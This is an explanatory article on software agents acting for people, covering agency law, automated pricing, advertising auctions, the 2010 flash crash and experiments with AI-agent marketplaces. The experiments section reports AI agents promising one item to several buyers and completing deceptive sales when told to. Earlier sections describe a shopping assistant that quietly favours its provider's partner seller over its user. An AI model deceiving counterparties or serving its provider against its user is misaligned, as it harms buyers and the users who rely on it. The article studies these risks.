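# Software that acts on behalf of people and organisations

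## Acting and acting on someone's behalf

Software that acts on behalf of people and organisations does things in their name that they would otherwise have to do themselves, such as placing orders, bidding at auctions, trading shares, answering mail and agreeing to terms. Some of these programs are short scripts that follow a fixed rule. Others run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and choose the steps towards a goal that a person gives them. Both kinds are software agents if they act for someone who doesn't direct each step. The narrower term "AI agent" refers to those built on a language model.

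The relation between such a program and the people it works for is much older than computers. Stockbrokers have the same relation to investors, and letting agents to landlords. One party acts, and the act counts for or against another. A useful name for this is representative agency. The person or organisation the agent acts for is the principal, and anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf is a third party.

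Software that acts on someone's behalf raises problems of attribution and accountability. Attribution means deciding whose act it was, such as which person or company made a sale or a promise. Accountability means deciding who has to explain the act, put it right and bear its consequences. Neither is hard with a pocket calculator, but both become hard once a program deals with strangers, spends money and has to work out what its instructions cover. Engineers and lawyers also use the word "agent" for different things, which makes these problems harder to discuss.

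### Two meanings of "agent"

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A program perceives keystrokes, files and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. Its designer judges how well it does by a performance measure, which scores the resulting states of the world. A cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up can do best by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. The definition does not specify whose purposes the measure should express. Russell and Norvig present the concept as a tool for analysing systems, and they accept that a pocket calculator could also be called an agent, though calling it one would hardly help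 anyone understand it.

To distinguish agents more clearly from other programs, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed existing definitions of "agent" and found two common uses of the word, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. Because acting for someone else is also acting, they set out to define the first, broader sense. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies, as they acknowledge, and so does a bacterium. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again.

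How much a program does by itself is a poor guide to whether it represents somebody. The payroll program does not qualify as an agent, yet the wages it transfers settle the employer's debts to the staff, while the thermostat does qualify but has no dealings with anyone. Much current writing on AI uses the wider sense of agency. Chai and Railton (2026), for example, describe it as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Commercial usage has mixed the two senses for decades. An IBM white paper that Franklin and Graesser quote described intelligent agents as software that works "on behalf of a user" with some degree of independence.

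For lawyers, only the second sense matters. Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent in computer science is an instrument that adds to our capacity, while an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality. They also point out that the standard computer-science model includes a programmer or user and an agent, but leaves out the person on the other side of the deal. Agency law includes this third party from the start.

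### The rules for human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is the usual American reference. It summarises judge-made law, and courts cite it although no legislature enacted it. Other countries set some of the boundaries differently but share the basic structure. Agency arises when a principal shows assent to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. They don't need a contract, and the agent doesn't have to be paid.

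An example from *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011), a textbook for law students, will illustrate most of the rules. A local band relies on an unpaid manager, Oliver, to arrange its bookings. The band is the principal, Oliver is the agent, and the bars where it plays are third parties. When Oliver, acting for the band, agrees a date with a bar, the contract is between the bar and the band.

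Whether he can do this depends on his authority. An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes the act. This authority covers more than the express instructions, because nobody can spell out everything. If the band asks Oliver to find a date in May, he may set the time of the sound check without asking. Desai and Riedl illustrate this implied authority with an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and is told nothing about cost. Paying $150 for a courier when the post would have charged $75 is probably within the assistant's authority. If the principal had set a limit of $100, it would not be, and the assistant might have to pay the extra $50, as Riedl and Desai (2025) note about a similar errand in *AI Agents and the Law*.

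A vague instruction may not give an agent authority to act. Suppose Oliver proposes a date and the band replies that it might be a good idea. Kleinberger considers the same reply in another of his examples and finds that it probably gives no authority, since a reasonable agent would have asked again before acting.

Apparent authority protects the third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. In the textbook example, the band fires Oliver one evening. The next morning he goes to a bar where the band has played before, poses as its manager, agrees a fee of $500, collects $100 of it in advance and keeps the money. His actual authority ended when he was fired, but Kleinberger thinks that the contract probably still binds the band. The band had played at that bar on dates Oliver had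 arranged, which showed the bar that he spoke for the band, and the bar had no reason to know that he had been fired. The advance is the doubtful part, because bars in the area normally paid after the show. The band could argue that a request for money up front should have prompted a phone call. A bar that had never dealt with the band would be in a much weaker position, because it would have only Oliver's word, and an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming it.

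The band might also decide that $500 is a good fee and ratify the deal by telling the bar that it will play. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, describes ratification as the principal's one-sided expression of consent to be bound by an earlier unauthorised act, with the same effect as if the authority had existed all along. A US appeals court applied limits to ratification in a case about unlawful advertising texts, which the American Law Institute reported in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018). The court held that four companies could not have ratified the messages because the sender was not their agent and did not claim to be. The sender was a fifth company's agent, but that company had not ratified them either, because it did not know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

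So far the bar has known that there is a band. If Oliver hires a van for a tour and signs in his own name, the van's owner has no chance to judge whether the band can pay. Agency law then makes the agent a party to the contract alongside the principal. It does the same if the owner knows that Oliver is acting for someone but not for whom. Desai and Riedl see this liability as an incentive for the agent to tell the third party who the principal is, since the agent is best placed to do so.

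Agents also owe duties to their principals. The duty of obedience requires them to stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. If a band tells its manager not to book shows on Sundays, the manager must comply even if the band gives no reason. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar work. A manager who books two bars for the same evening does not meet this standard. The duty of disclosure requires Oliver to pass on what he learns in the job, such as a better offer from the bar across the street.

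Loyalty, the broadest duty, requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, that includes taking no material benefit from a third party. If a bar pays Oliver $50 for bringing the band there, he breaches this duty even if the bar is a good place to play. The band can consent, but only after he has dealt with it in good faith and told it every material fact he knows or should know. An agent who breaks these duties may have to hand over the gain and sometimes pay punitive damages. In return, the principal reimburses expenses and legal costs that the agent incurs while acting within the authority given.

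An agent can have the authority to bind a principal while breaching a duty to that principal. Oliver pocketed the $100, but Kleinberger points out that this doesn't affect the bar's claim, because apparent authority extends even to a fraudulent agent. The band has to honour the deal and then pursue Oliver for the money. These rules depend on the agent being able to agree to a task, form reasonable beliefs and pay damages. Lawyers disagree about whether a program can hold authority or owe duties at all, and Kleinberger says that it cannot be an agent.

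### Computers as surrogate agents

Philosophers came to the same relation by asking whether a computer could ever be a moral agent. They had mostly pictured a moral agent as an individual pursuing personal desires within the limits of morality, and so they ended up arguing about intelligence and consciousness. Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, proposed a different human model, which they call surrogate agency. A surrogate agent, such as a lawyer, a stockbroker or a manager of entertainers, pursues the interests of a client. The agent's personal interest in the work lies in filling the role properly, and the role brings its own rights and wrongs, which philosophers call role morality.

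The relationship between a user and a program is similar in structure to that between a client and a broker. The user puts the program to work for an outcome the user wants, gives it information and expects it to keep within certain limits. The program does not need a mind for any of this. Johnson and Powers do attribute "a kind of intentionality" to technological artefacts, by which they mean that artefacts are directed at human capabilities and behaviour whether or not they are intelligent.

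Johnson and Powers also examine where the parallel between human surrogates and computer agents fails. A human surrogate is often responsible for gathering information and keeping it up to date, whereas the adequacy of a computer agent's information depends on the program and on the person it serves. They also ask whether a program could recognise when it is proper to give a client's information to others, such as a government or a marketing agency. A client can sue a broker who fails to meet accepted standards of diligence or of respect for the limits of their authority. Johnson and Powers infer that somebody should develop such standards for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. They ask whether the agents, their designers or both would then be accountable, and what form that accountability might take.

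Johnson had already limited how far the comparison could go. In *Computer systems* (2006), she uses a traditional account on which human behaviour counts as action when five conditions hold: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; there is an outward event; the mental states cause it; it has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Computers can meet the last four conditions but never the first. She concludes that a computer system is not a moral agent on its own, and that designer, artefact and user all belong in the moral assessment of what happens. This is in slight tension with the joint chapter, whose aim is to reveal "the moral agency of computers". The two are compatible if agency in the chapter means only the kind that goes with a role. That modest reading also has wider support. Tollon, who examines a later version of the account by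 Johnson and Merel Noorman, finds it unproblematic to describe artificial systems as "acting for" someone and has reservations only about the further idea of autonomous agency. Powers has since taken a position that he says departs "significantly" from the joint work.

Surrogate agency describes well what users expect from such programs, but it is less helpful about conflicts of interest. A stockbroker who cheats usually does so for personal gain. A program has no financial interest of its own, but the provider, the company that builds or runs it, does, and may keep adjusting the program for as long as it is in service. The surrogate model includes the provider only as a designer. Riedl and Desai put the company at the centre of what they call the agentic loyalty problem, in which an AI agent may serve the interests of the business that supplies it at the expense of the user who gave it the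 task.

### Three tests

The legal rules and the surrogate model together suggest three tests for whether something acts on another's behalf: whose interests the act serves, who authorised it, and whom it binds. The answers can differ. On the morning after his dismissal, Oliver served his own interests, had nobody's authority and probably bound the band. For this reason, Kleinberger warns his students not to ask simply whether X is Y's agent, but whether X is Y's agent for the purpose of a particular consequence. He gives the example of Mr Jaggers, the lawyer in *Great Expectations*, who is an unnamed benefactor's agent for delivering money to Pip but apparently not for receiving Pip's thanks, which he declines to pass on.

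A household thermostat resembles an agent in that it serves the householder's interests and acts on the householder's authority, given by setting the dial to, say, 20 degrees. It does not bind the householder to anything, though, because it deals with no third party. The householder owes the gas company money under a contract the householder signed, and the thermostat only affects how much. A thermostat that could switch the household to another supplier's tariff could bind the householder, even if it had the same sensor and dial.

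The email auto-reply comes closer to acting on someone's behalf. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard, groups these programs by the party they respond for. A holiday notice responds for one person, a virus filter responds for everyone on a server, and a calendar that accepts appointments by email responds for a service. The sender of the original message should be able to tell which kind of reply they have received. A personal reply should carry the absent user's name, and the software must let that user choose the name and address shown. The user's interest and authority are both fairly clear, because the user wants correspondents to know about the absence and has switched the notice on.

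Whether an out-of-office message binds the user depends on what it contains. An ordinary one promises nothing. In Kleinberger's example, a traveller named Naomi emails a guide to ask whether he will hire a replacement on her behalf. He becomes her agent when he answers "Sure", even though she has not read his answer, and the out-of-office message he gets back does not change that. If the message had offered a discount to everyone who wrote that week, a correspondent might well be able to hold her to it.

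All three tests are relevant to a shopping assistant, an AI agent that finds goods and pays for them. There is a seller, money changes hands, and somebody acquires a duty to pay. The assistant is meant to serve the user, but Riedl and Desai imagine one that has to find an item for less than $500, sees it at $425 and $450, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. The example doesn't show how often real assistants behave like this. The source of the assistant's authority is also less clear than it was for the auto-reply. The user states the task, but the objective that the program pursues may come from its developer, from the user or from both. The seller may not know whose order it is.

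### The printer case

A hypothetical purchase illustrates these difficulties together. Ana tells her shopping assistant to order a printer for under 150 euros. It buys one for 140 euros, but the printer is non-refundable and comes with a compulsory ink subscription at 12 euros a month. The seller pays the assistant's provider a commission. The seller is a deployer, an organisation that uses a software agent in its own business, and its agent, rather than a person, accepts the order.

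The price on the label is within the limit. The total cost is 152 euros with one month's ink and 284 euros with a year's.

It is unclear whether Ana authorised this. She asked for a printer and set a price limit, but she didn't mention subscriptions or refunds. A human assistant might have thought the limit applied only to the printer, or might have realised that they should ask her about a monthly charge first. If the assistant exceeded its authority, the seller could still try to argue that the order appeared to be authorised. It would then have to point to something Ana did that created that appearance, and it is not obvious what that would be. It is also not obvious who at the seller could have believed the order was hers, since a program took it.

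A person who bought the printer for Ana and took the commission without telling her would breach the duty of loyalty, whether or not a better printer was on sale elsewhere. Here the commission went to the assistant's provider, a company Ana may know only as the name on an app, and it may or may not have influenced the assistant's choice. Does the provider owe her the same duty as a human agent, and would a line about commissions in its terms of service count as telling her?

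Somebody has to pay for a printer that Ana may not want and a subscription that she did not ask for. It could be Ana, who gave the instruction; the provider, whose program interpreted it; or the seller, who chose to let software accept orders from other software. Another question is whether Ana has approved the purchase if she unpacks the printer and prints a page before reading the terms.

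## The programs behind an everyday purchase

Suppose Ana had ordered the printer from a shop's website without an assistant. Several programs would still have acted during the purchase, most of them on behalf of someone else.

The browser comes closest to being Ana's own program. Web engineers call it a user agent because it fetches pages and interacts with them on a person's behalf. It downloads the shop's page, fills in her address and sends the order once she clicks. Ana is its principal, although she did not choose every setting, and the company that makes the browser may earn money from some of them, such as the default search engine. The browser also carries out instructions that arrive with each page, and those serve whoever wrote the page.

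The price she sees may come from a pricing program acting for the shop. Sellers on Amazon can set a rule to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012). More complex programs look for the price most likely to win a prominent position on the site.

When Ana enters her card number, two programs check the payment. The shop's fraud check uses details such as the delivery address, the device and the size of the order to estimate the risk that someone else is using her card. A specialist company may run this program, but it acts for the shop, which can lose both the printer and the money if the card was stolen. The request then travels through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's approval program compares the amount with Ana's balance or credit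 limit, applies the bank's own fraud rules and approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds. This program acts for the bank, which loses very little if it mistakes a genuine purchase for fraud, although Ana may miss the last printer at that price.

The shop then emails a confirmation, and a filter at Ana's mail company sorts it into her inbox or junk folder. The filter acts for Ana, who doesn't want spam, and for the mail company, which uses the same filter for all its customers. If the filter wrongly sends the confirmation to junk, Ana may never see the notice that she cannot return the printer.

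Another group of programs ran before Ana reached the shop. She got there by clicking an advertisement beside a printer review on a news site, and the advertiser had won that space in an auction while the page was loading.

### The advertising auction

The advertising industry calls this real-time bidding. When Ana opens the review, code in the page makes her browser contact an advertising exchange, a marketplace that sells the empty space for the news site. The exchange sends a bid request to bidding companies. The request describes the page, the size of the space, her type of device and her rough location, and it often carries an identifier that lets bidders recognise her from visits to other sites. It also states a minimum price and a deadline, usually around 100 milliseconds, which includes the time the request and the reply take to cross the network.

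A large exchange may connect hundreds of companies, and it commonly sends a single request to dozens of them. Each bidding company works for many advertisers, so its program first chooses among its own clients. Suppose a printer maker will pay 2 euros for a click, and the program estimates from Ana's recent browsing that 3 in 1,000 people like her would click. Showing her the advertisement is then worth 0.6 cents, or 6 euros per thousand showings, the unit in which the industry quotes prices. The program makes this calculation for every client whose campaign fits, picks the highest value and sends a bid.

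If the exchange asks 40 companies, perhaps 25 don't want the space, 5 answer too late and 10 bid in time. The highest bid might be 6 euros and the next 4.50 euros. Exchanges used to follow a second-price rule, under which the winner paid the runner-up's bid or a cent more, so a program could safely bid the full value. Most have since moved to a first-price rule, under which the winner pays its own bid. Bidding programs therefore bid less than the full value, perhaps 5 euros, and try to predict what the others will offer. The exchange then passes the winning advertisement to Ana's browser, where it appears a moment after the text.

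The program that bids acts for the advertiser, and the program that sells acts for the news site. A company that supplies tools to both sides, as Google has for years, acts for two principals with opposite interests in the price. Nobody in the auction acts for Ana, although her browser started it and supplied much of the information.

### The automated share of web traffic

By two separate counts, more than half of the requests that websites receive now come from automated programs, or bots. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at just over 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Imperva, a Thales company, sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in high numbers.

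The other count comes from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects millions of websites and bases its statistics on the requests it handles for them. Cloudflare also sells tools against bots. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted on 3 June 2026 that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content. This figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that contain the text and layout of web pages, whereas Imperva's also covers the calls that apps and other programs make to a site's servers. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, therefore advises against averaging the two.

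Both companies count requests, so neither figure shows how many purchases involve a bot. One program that copies a shop's whole catalogue may make thousands of requests, while Ana's purchase may take a few dozen. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* reports that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests during 2025, a smaller share than the headlines suggest. Many of those requests came from crawlers, which collect pages for an AI company and not for a customer.

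In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction that these statistics omit. Most earlier bots did things that no human visitor could do alone, such as harvesting data or checking every competitor's price. An AI agent can limit itself to what its user would be entitled to do on the same site. Websites often block both.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

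One could, with some effort, identify the principals behind all these programs, but the programs may together produce a result that nobody intended. In a well-documented example from the spring of 2011, a researcher in a biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes how he tracked the prices of the two new copies for the next week or so and worked out the rules that set them.

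Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its only rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. On the second day, bordeebook's copy reached $3,536,675.57. In the next round, profnath's price rose to about $3.53 million and bordeebook's to about $4.49 million. The product of the two factors is roughly 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by almost 27%.

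Eisen could only guess at the reasons for the two rules. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than anyone else. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have the book. Its many good ratings might attract a buyer at a higher price, and the margin would cover buying the book elsewhere and posting it on. Both rules make commercial sense against a rival whose price does not change. If the rival charged a steady $50, profnath would charge $49.92 and bordeebook $63.53, and the prices would stay there.

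Because each rule set a price as a multiple of the other seller's, prices would rise without limit if the product of the two factors was above 1 and fall towards zero if it was below 1. Since profnath's factor was 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would make prices rise. Neither seller had set a maximum. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From those prices, the same rules would have taken 51 rounds to pass $23 million again.

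### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

As far as anyone knows, the spiral harmed nobody, because no one had to buy the book about flies. A year earlier, programs had interacted on the American financial markets, where more was at stake. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the events in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length and adds an analysis of individual trades.

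At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it already held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This added to the trading volume, and because the fund's program tied its sales to 9% of that volume, it could sell faster even though few lasting buyers had arrived. Other traders bought the futures as their price fell and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

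By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The futures exchange's safeguard program then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades began with small investors' orders. The sell orders in the market included stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Some programs therefore followed their principals' instructions exactly, but at prices the principals are very unlikely to have expected. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

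Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade in the contract on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The traders they classed as intermediaries, who buy to resell soon afterwards, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A malfunction in the high-frequency programs is therefore an unlikely explanation. The fund's role is less settled. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders priced to trade at once, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were priced that way.

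### Markets of AI agents

The programs in both episodes followed short, simple rules. AI agents choose their own steps, which could make them more sensible than the booksellers' software or just harder to predict. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by building markets in which AI agents do the trading.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. If the order meets every requirement, the customer's gain is the value of the meal, set at twice the average price, minus the price paid. If it misses any requirement, the customer loses the whole price paid.

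When the agents received the three best matches for each request, two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the highest possible total gain. Total gains were lower with an ordinary text search, and lower still when the search returned more results. Lengthening the list from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

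The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired building contractors (60% for first offers and 13.3% for third offers). They suspect the two weaknesses are connected, because an agent with a longer list writes to more unsuitable businesses, and one of those may answer first. They also expect businesses in such a market to invest in faster replies instead of better food or lower prices. Their simulation could not test that, because its agents did not learn from earlier orders. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

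Later experiments with newer models looked at how agents set prices. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a year in which five AI-run firms sold the same product. Each buyer looked at three firms and chose the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran all five, they undercut one another until prices were below cost, and 87% of them went bankrupt. The surviving firm then charged 3.42 times the cost. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT-5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose firms settled at a modest profit without being told to.

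Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. This prevented most bankruptcies when each buyer saw only one firm. When buyers compared all five, more than 65% of firms still failed, even when every firm had the instruction. Each of these figures comes from only three runs. *Market-Bench* (2026) found a similar split among 20 trading agents, a few of which kept increasing their capital while most struggled to break even.

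Agents in another experiment held out for better prices instead of undercutting. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) placed 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use. Both sides post prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each agent was given the most it could pay or the least it could accept, but not the limits of the others. Six trades a round at about $2 would have achieved all the possible gains. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders approach such a price within a few rounds. Agents running on GPT-5.4 made on average only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing profitable deals. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, achieving 91% of the possible gains by the fifth round, though its prices were still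 about three times as scattered as those of Smith's students. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare model sizes and do not claim that smaller models trade better in general.

Agents can also fail the people on the other side of a deal. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran second-hand markets with 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then put the model under test in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. The platform did not reserve an item once the seller had accepted an offer, as in many real markets where people arrange sales by message. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. One GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to two buyers. The number of such attempts rose from 71 to 107 when the agents also had sales targets and deadlines.

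Wang and colleagues also told the agents to exploit other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't have. The platform then recorded 33.4% of the sellers' agreed deals as complete although the item was missing or in worse condition than described, up from 15.4%. With GPT-5.4, the share was 55.5%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33. This gain depends largely on whether buyers inspect items before they confirm the deal. If every inspection revealed the problem and the buyer then refused the item, agents would earn an average of $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones.

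In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told the model Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5 and others the less capable Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, at a median price of $12. Participants rated the deals almost equally fair whichever model they had, and 11 of the 28 who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other preferred the Haiku result. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers might have received less friendly treatment.

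### Outcomes with one author and outcomes without

We can test whether a single program caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would still have happened if everyone else's program had behaved normally. The bank's refusal of a card, the duplicate snowboard that one man's agent bought for him, and the double promise of the tablet all pass this test. A single seller's agent made the double promise, though its principal hadn't instructed it to. In the markets where Wang and colleagues ordered the agents to cheat, the order came from the principal.

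One party can also run many programs. Karten and colleagues built a second market, for used cars, in which one deceiver ran up to 9 of the 12 sellers and replaced any identity whose ratings fell too low. These sellers would have looked unrelated to a buyer. With nine identities, the deceiver took between 10% and 17% of all revenue.

The $23 million price fails the test, since neither rule could have produced it against a rival whose price stayed the same. Each individual price was still set by one seller, and if someone had ordered the book for $23,698,655.93, that seller would clearly have been bordeebook. But the upward spiral can't be attributed to either seller alone. Some theorists respond to such cases by treating the network itself as the actor.

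The price in an advertising auction also depends on several programs at once, but few people would find its origin puzzling, because the exchange wrote the rule that turns bids into a price and can explain any result. No one had written a comparable rule for the two booksellers, and Amazon, which displayed both prices, had evidently set no limit that would have stopped them.

The flash crash lies between these cases. The fund company chose to sell without a price limit, and the regulators concluded that a large automated sale of this kind can set off extreme price movements. But the company sold futures, and its order moved 300 other securities to absurd prices only because other programs resold the contracts, linked the two markets and carried out small investors' stop-loss orders.

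In the simulated bankruptcies, no single firm could have driven prices below cost and kept them there unless its rivals followed. The same model ran all five firms. When Karten and colleagues replaced that model, Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and left the market unchanged, the bankruptcies stopped. Five real shops that rent their pricing agent from the same provider could be in a similar position. Each would be the principal of its own agent, but a company that sells nothing in their market would have shaped how all five respond to one another.

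## First view: software is a tool and its user acts

The simplest rule of attribution treats a program like any other equipment. If a company's fax machine sends an order, the company has placed the order. The American Law Institute's Restatement applies the same rule to software. One of its comments describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so they cannot be agents in the legal sense. The user can be an individual or a company. In the printer case, Ana and the seller were each using a program.

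DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a principal or an agent has to be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. Companies and governments qualify, and even a child can act as an agent, but a program cannot be either, however capable it is. DeMott compares a program to a ship. Maritime lawyers speak of a ship's agents, and the ship itself can sometimes be held liable, but it neither appoints those agents nor controls the lawyer who defends it.

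The rule also covers programs that malfunction in ways neither their designer nor their user anticipated. Under agency law, the consequences for the user are the same as with a faulty typewriter or calculator. Users may therefore be liable where an employer might not be. An employer is not liable for harm that an employee causes on a "frolic", such as a detour in the company van to visit a friend. DeMott rejects the comparison between that employee and a malfunctioning program, because the program, like a typewriter, has no private purpose.

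### Why users should answer

The best practical argument for the rule is that people would exploit any other. Suppose a trader's program agrees to buy 1,000 barrels of oil next month at $70 each. If the price rises to $80, the trader keeps the contract and gains $10,000. If it falls to $60, the seller should gain $10,000, but the trader would like to escape the contract by arguing that no human approved it. If the law allowed this, anyone who bought through software could keep the good bargains and cancel the bad ones, and few people would sell to them.

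The user can also prevent trouble more easily than the third party, who usually can't see how the program works or what its user told it. The user can set a spending limit, insist on approving each order or decide not to use the program. The user takes the profit, too, when the program does well. If the act were not treated as the user's, there might be nobody to hold responsible, since the program has no money to pay with.

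A US federal appeals court reasoned this way in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972). An insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy and backdated it to before a fatal accident. The court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that the computer had only followed the information and directions people had given it.

### Contracts that no person reads

Contract law needed some adjustment to accommodate such programs. A contract traditionally requires two parties who intend to agree, but if one program accepts another's offer while no one is watching, nobody intends anything at that moment. Every American state except New York has dealt with this by enacting a model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999).

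Section 2 of the Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official commentary treats the electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button they know will complete the order. According to the commentary, the intention needed to form a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. It therefore dates from when somebody set the program up, which may be months before the contract.

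Section 10 gives the most protection to people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. Suppose Ana shops without an assistant and orders 11 printers instead of 1, and the seller's program gives her no chance to check or correct the number. She can avoid the contract if she tells the seller promptly once she notices, takes reasonable steps to return the printers and has not used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms. A person whose own program made the error has no similar right under the section and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

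The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could only operate within its preset programming. But they foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and their commentary left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The narrower federal E-SIGN Act (2000) bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law to determine whose action it was.

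The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a text that countries can choose to enact. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under article 8, an unexpected action is still attributed to the user, but the other party cannot rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

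If a shop's pricing program offers a 140-euro printer for 1.40 euros, a customer who orders 50 has presumably realised something is wrong, and the shop does not have to deliver. If the program offers the printer for 119 euros by mistake, the customer has no reason to suspect an error and can insist on the sale. Article 8 therefore leaves users bound by most of their programs' errors but makes an exception for obvious ones. This exception is harder to apply when the customer is also using a program, because no person knew the price at the time.

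### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a trading firm "knew" about sales between programs. The firm, B2C2, had a program that continually offered to buy and sell on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange without human involvement, basing its prices on the other orders there. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had designed the program, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to work from.

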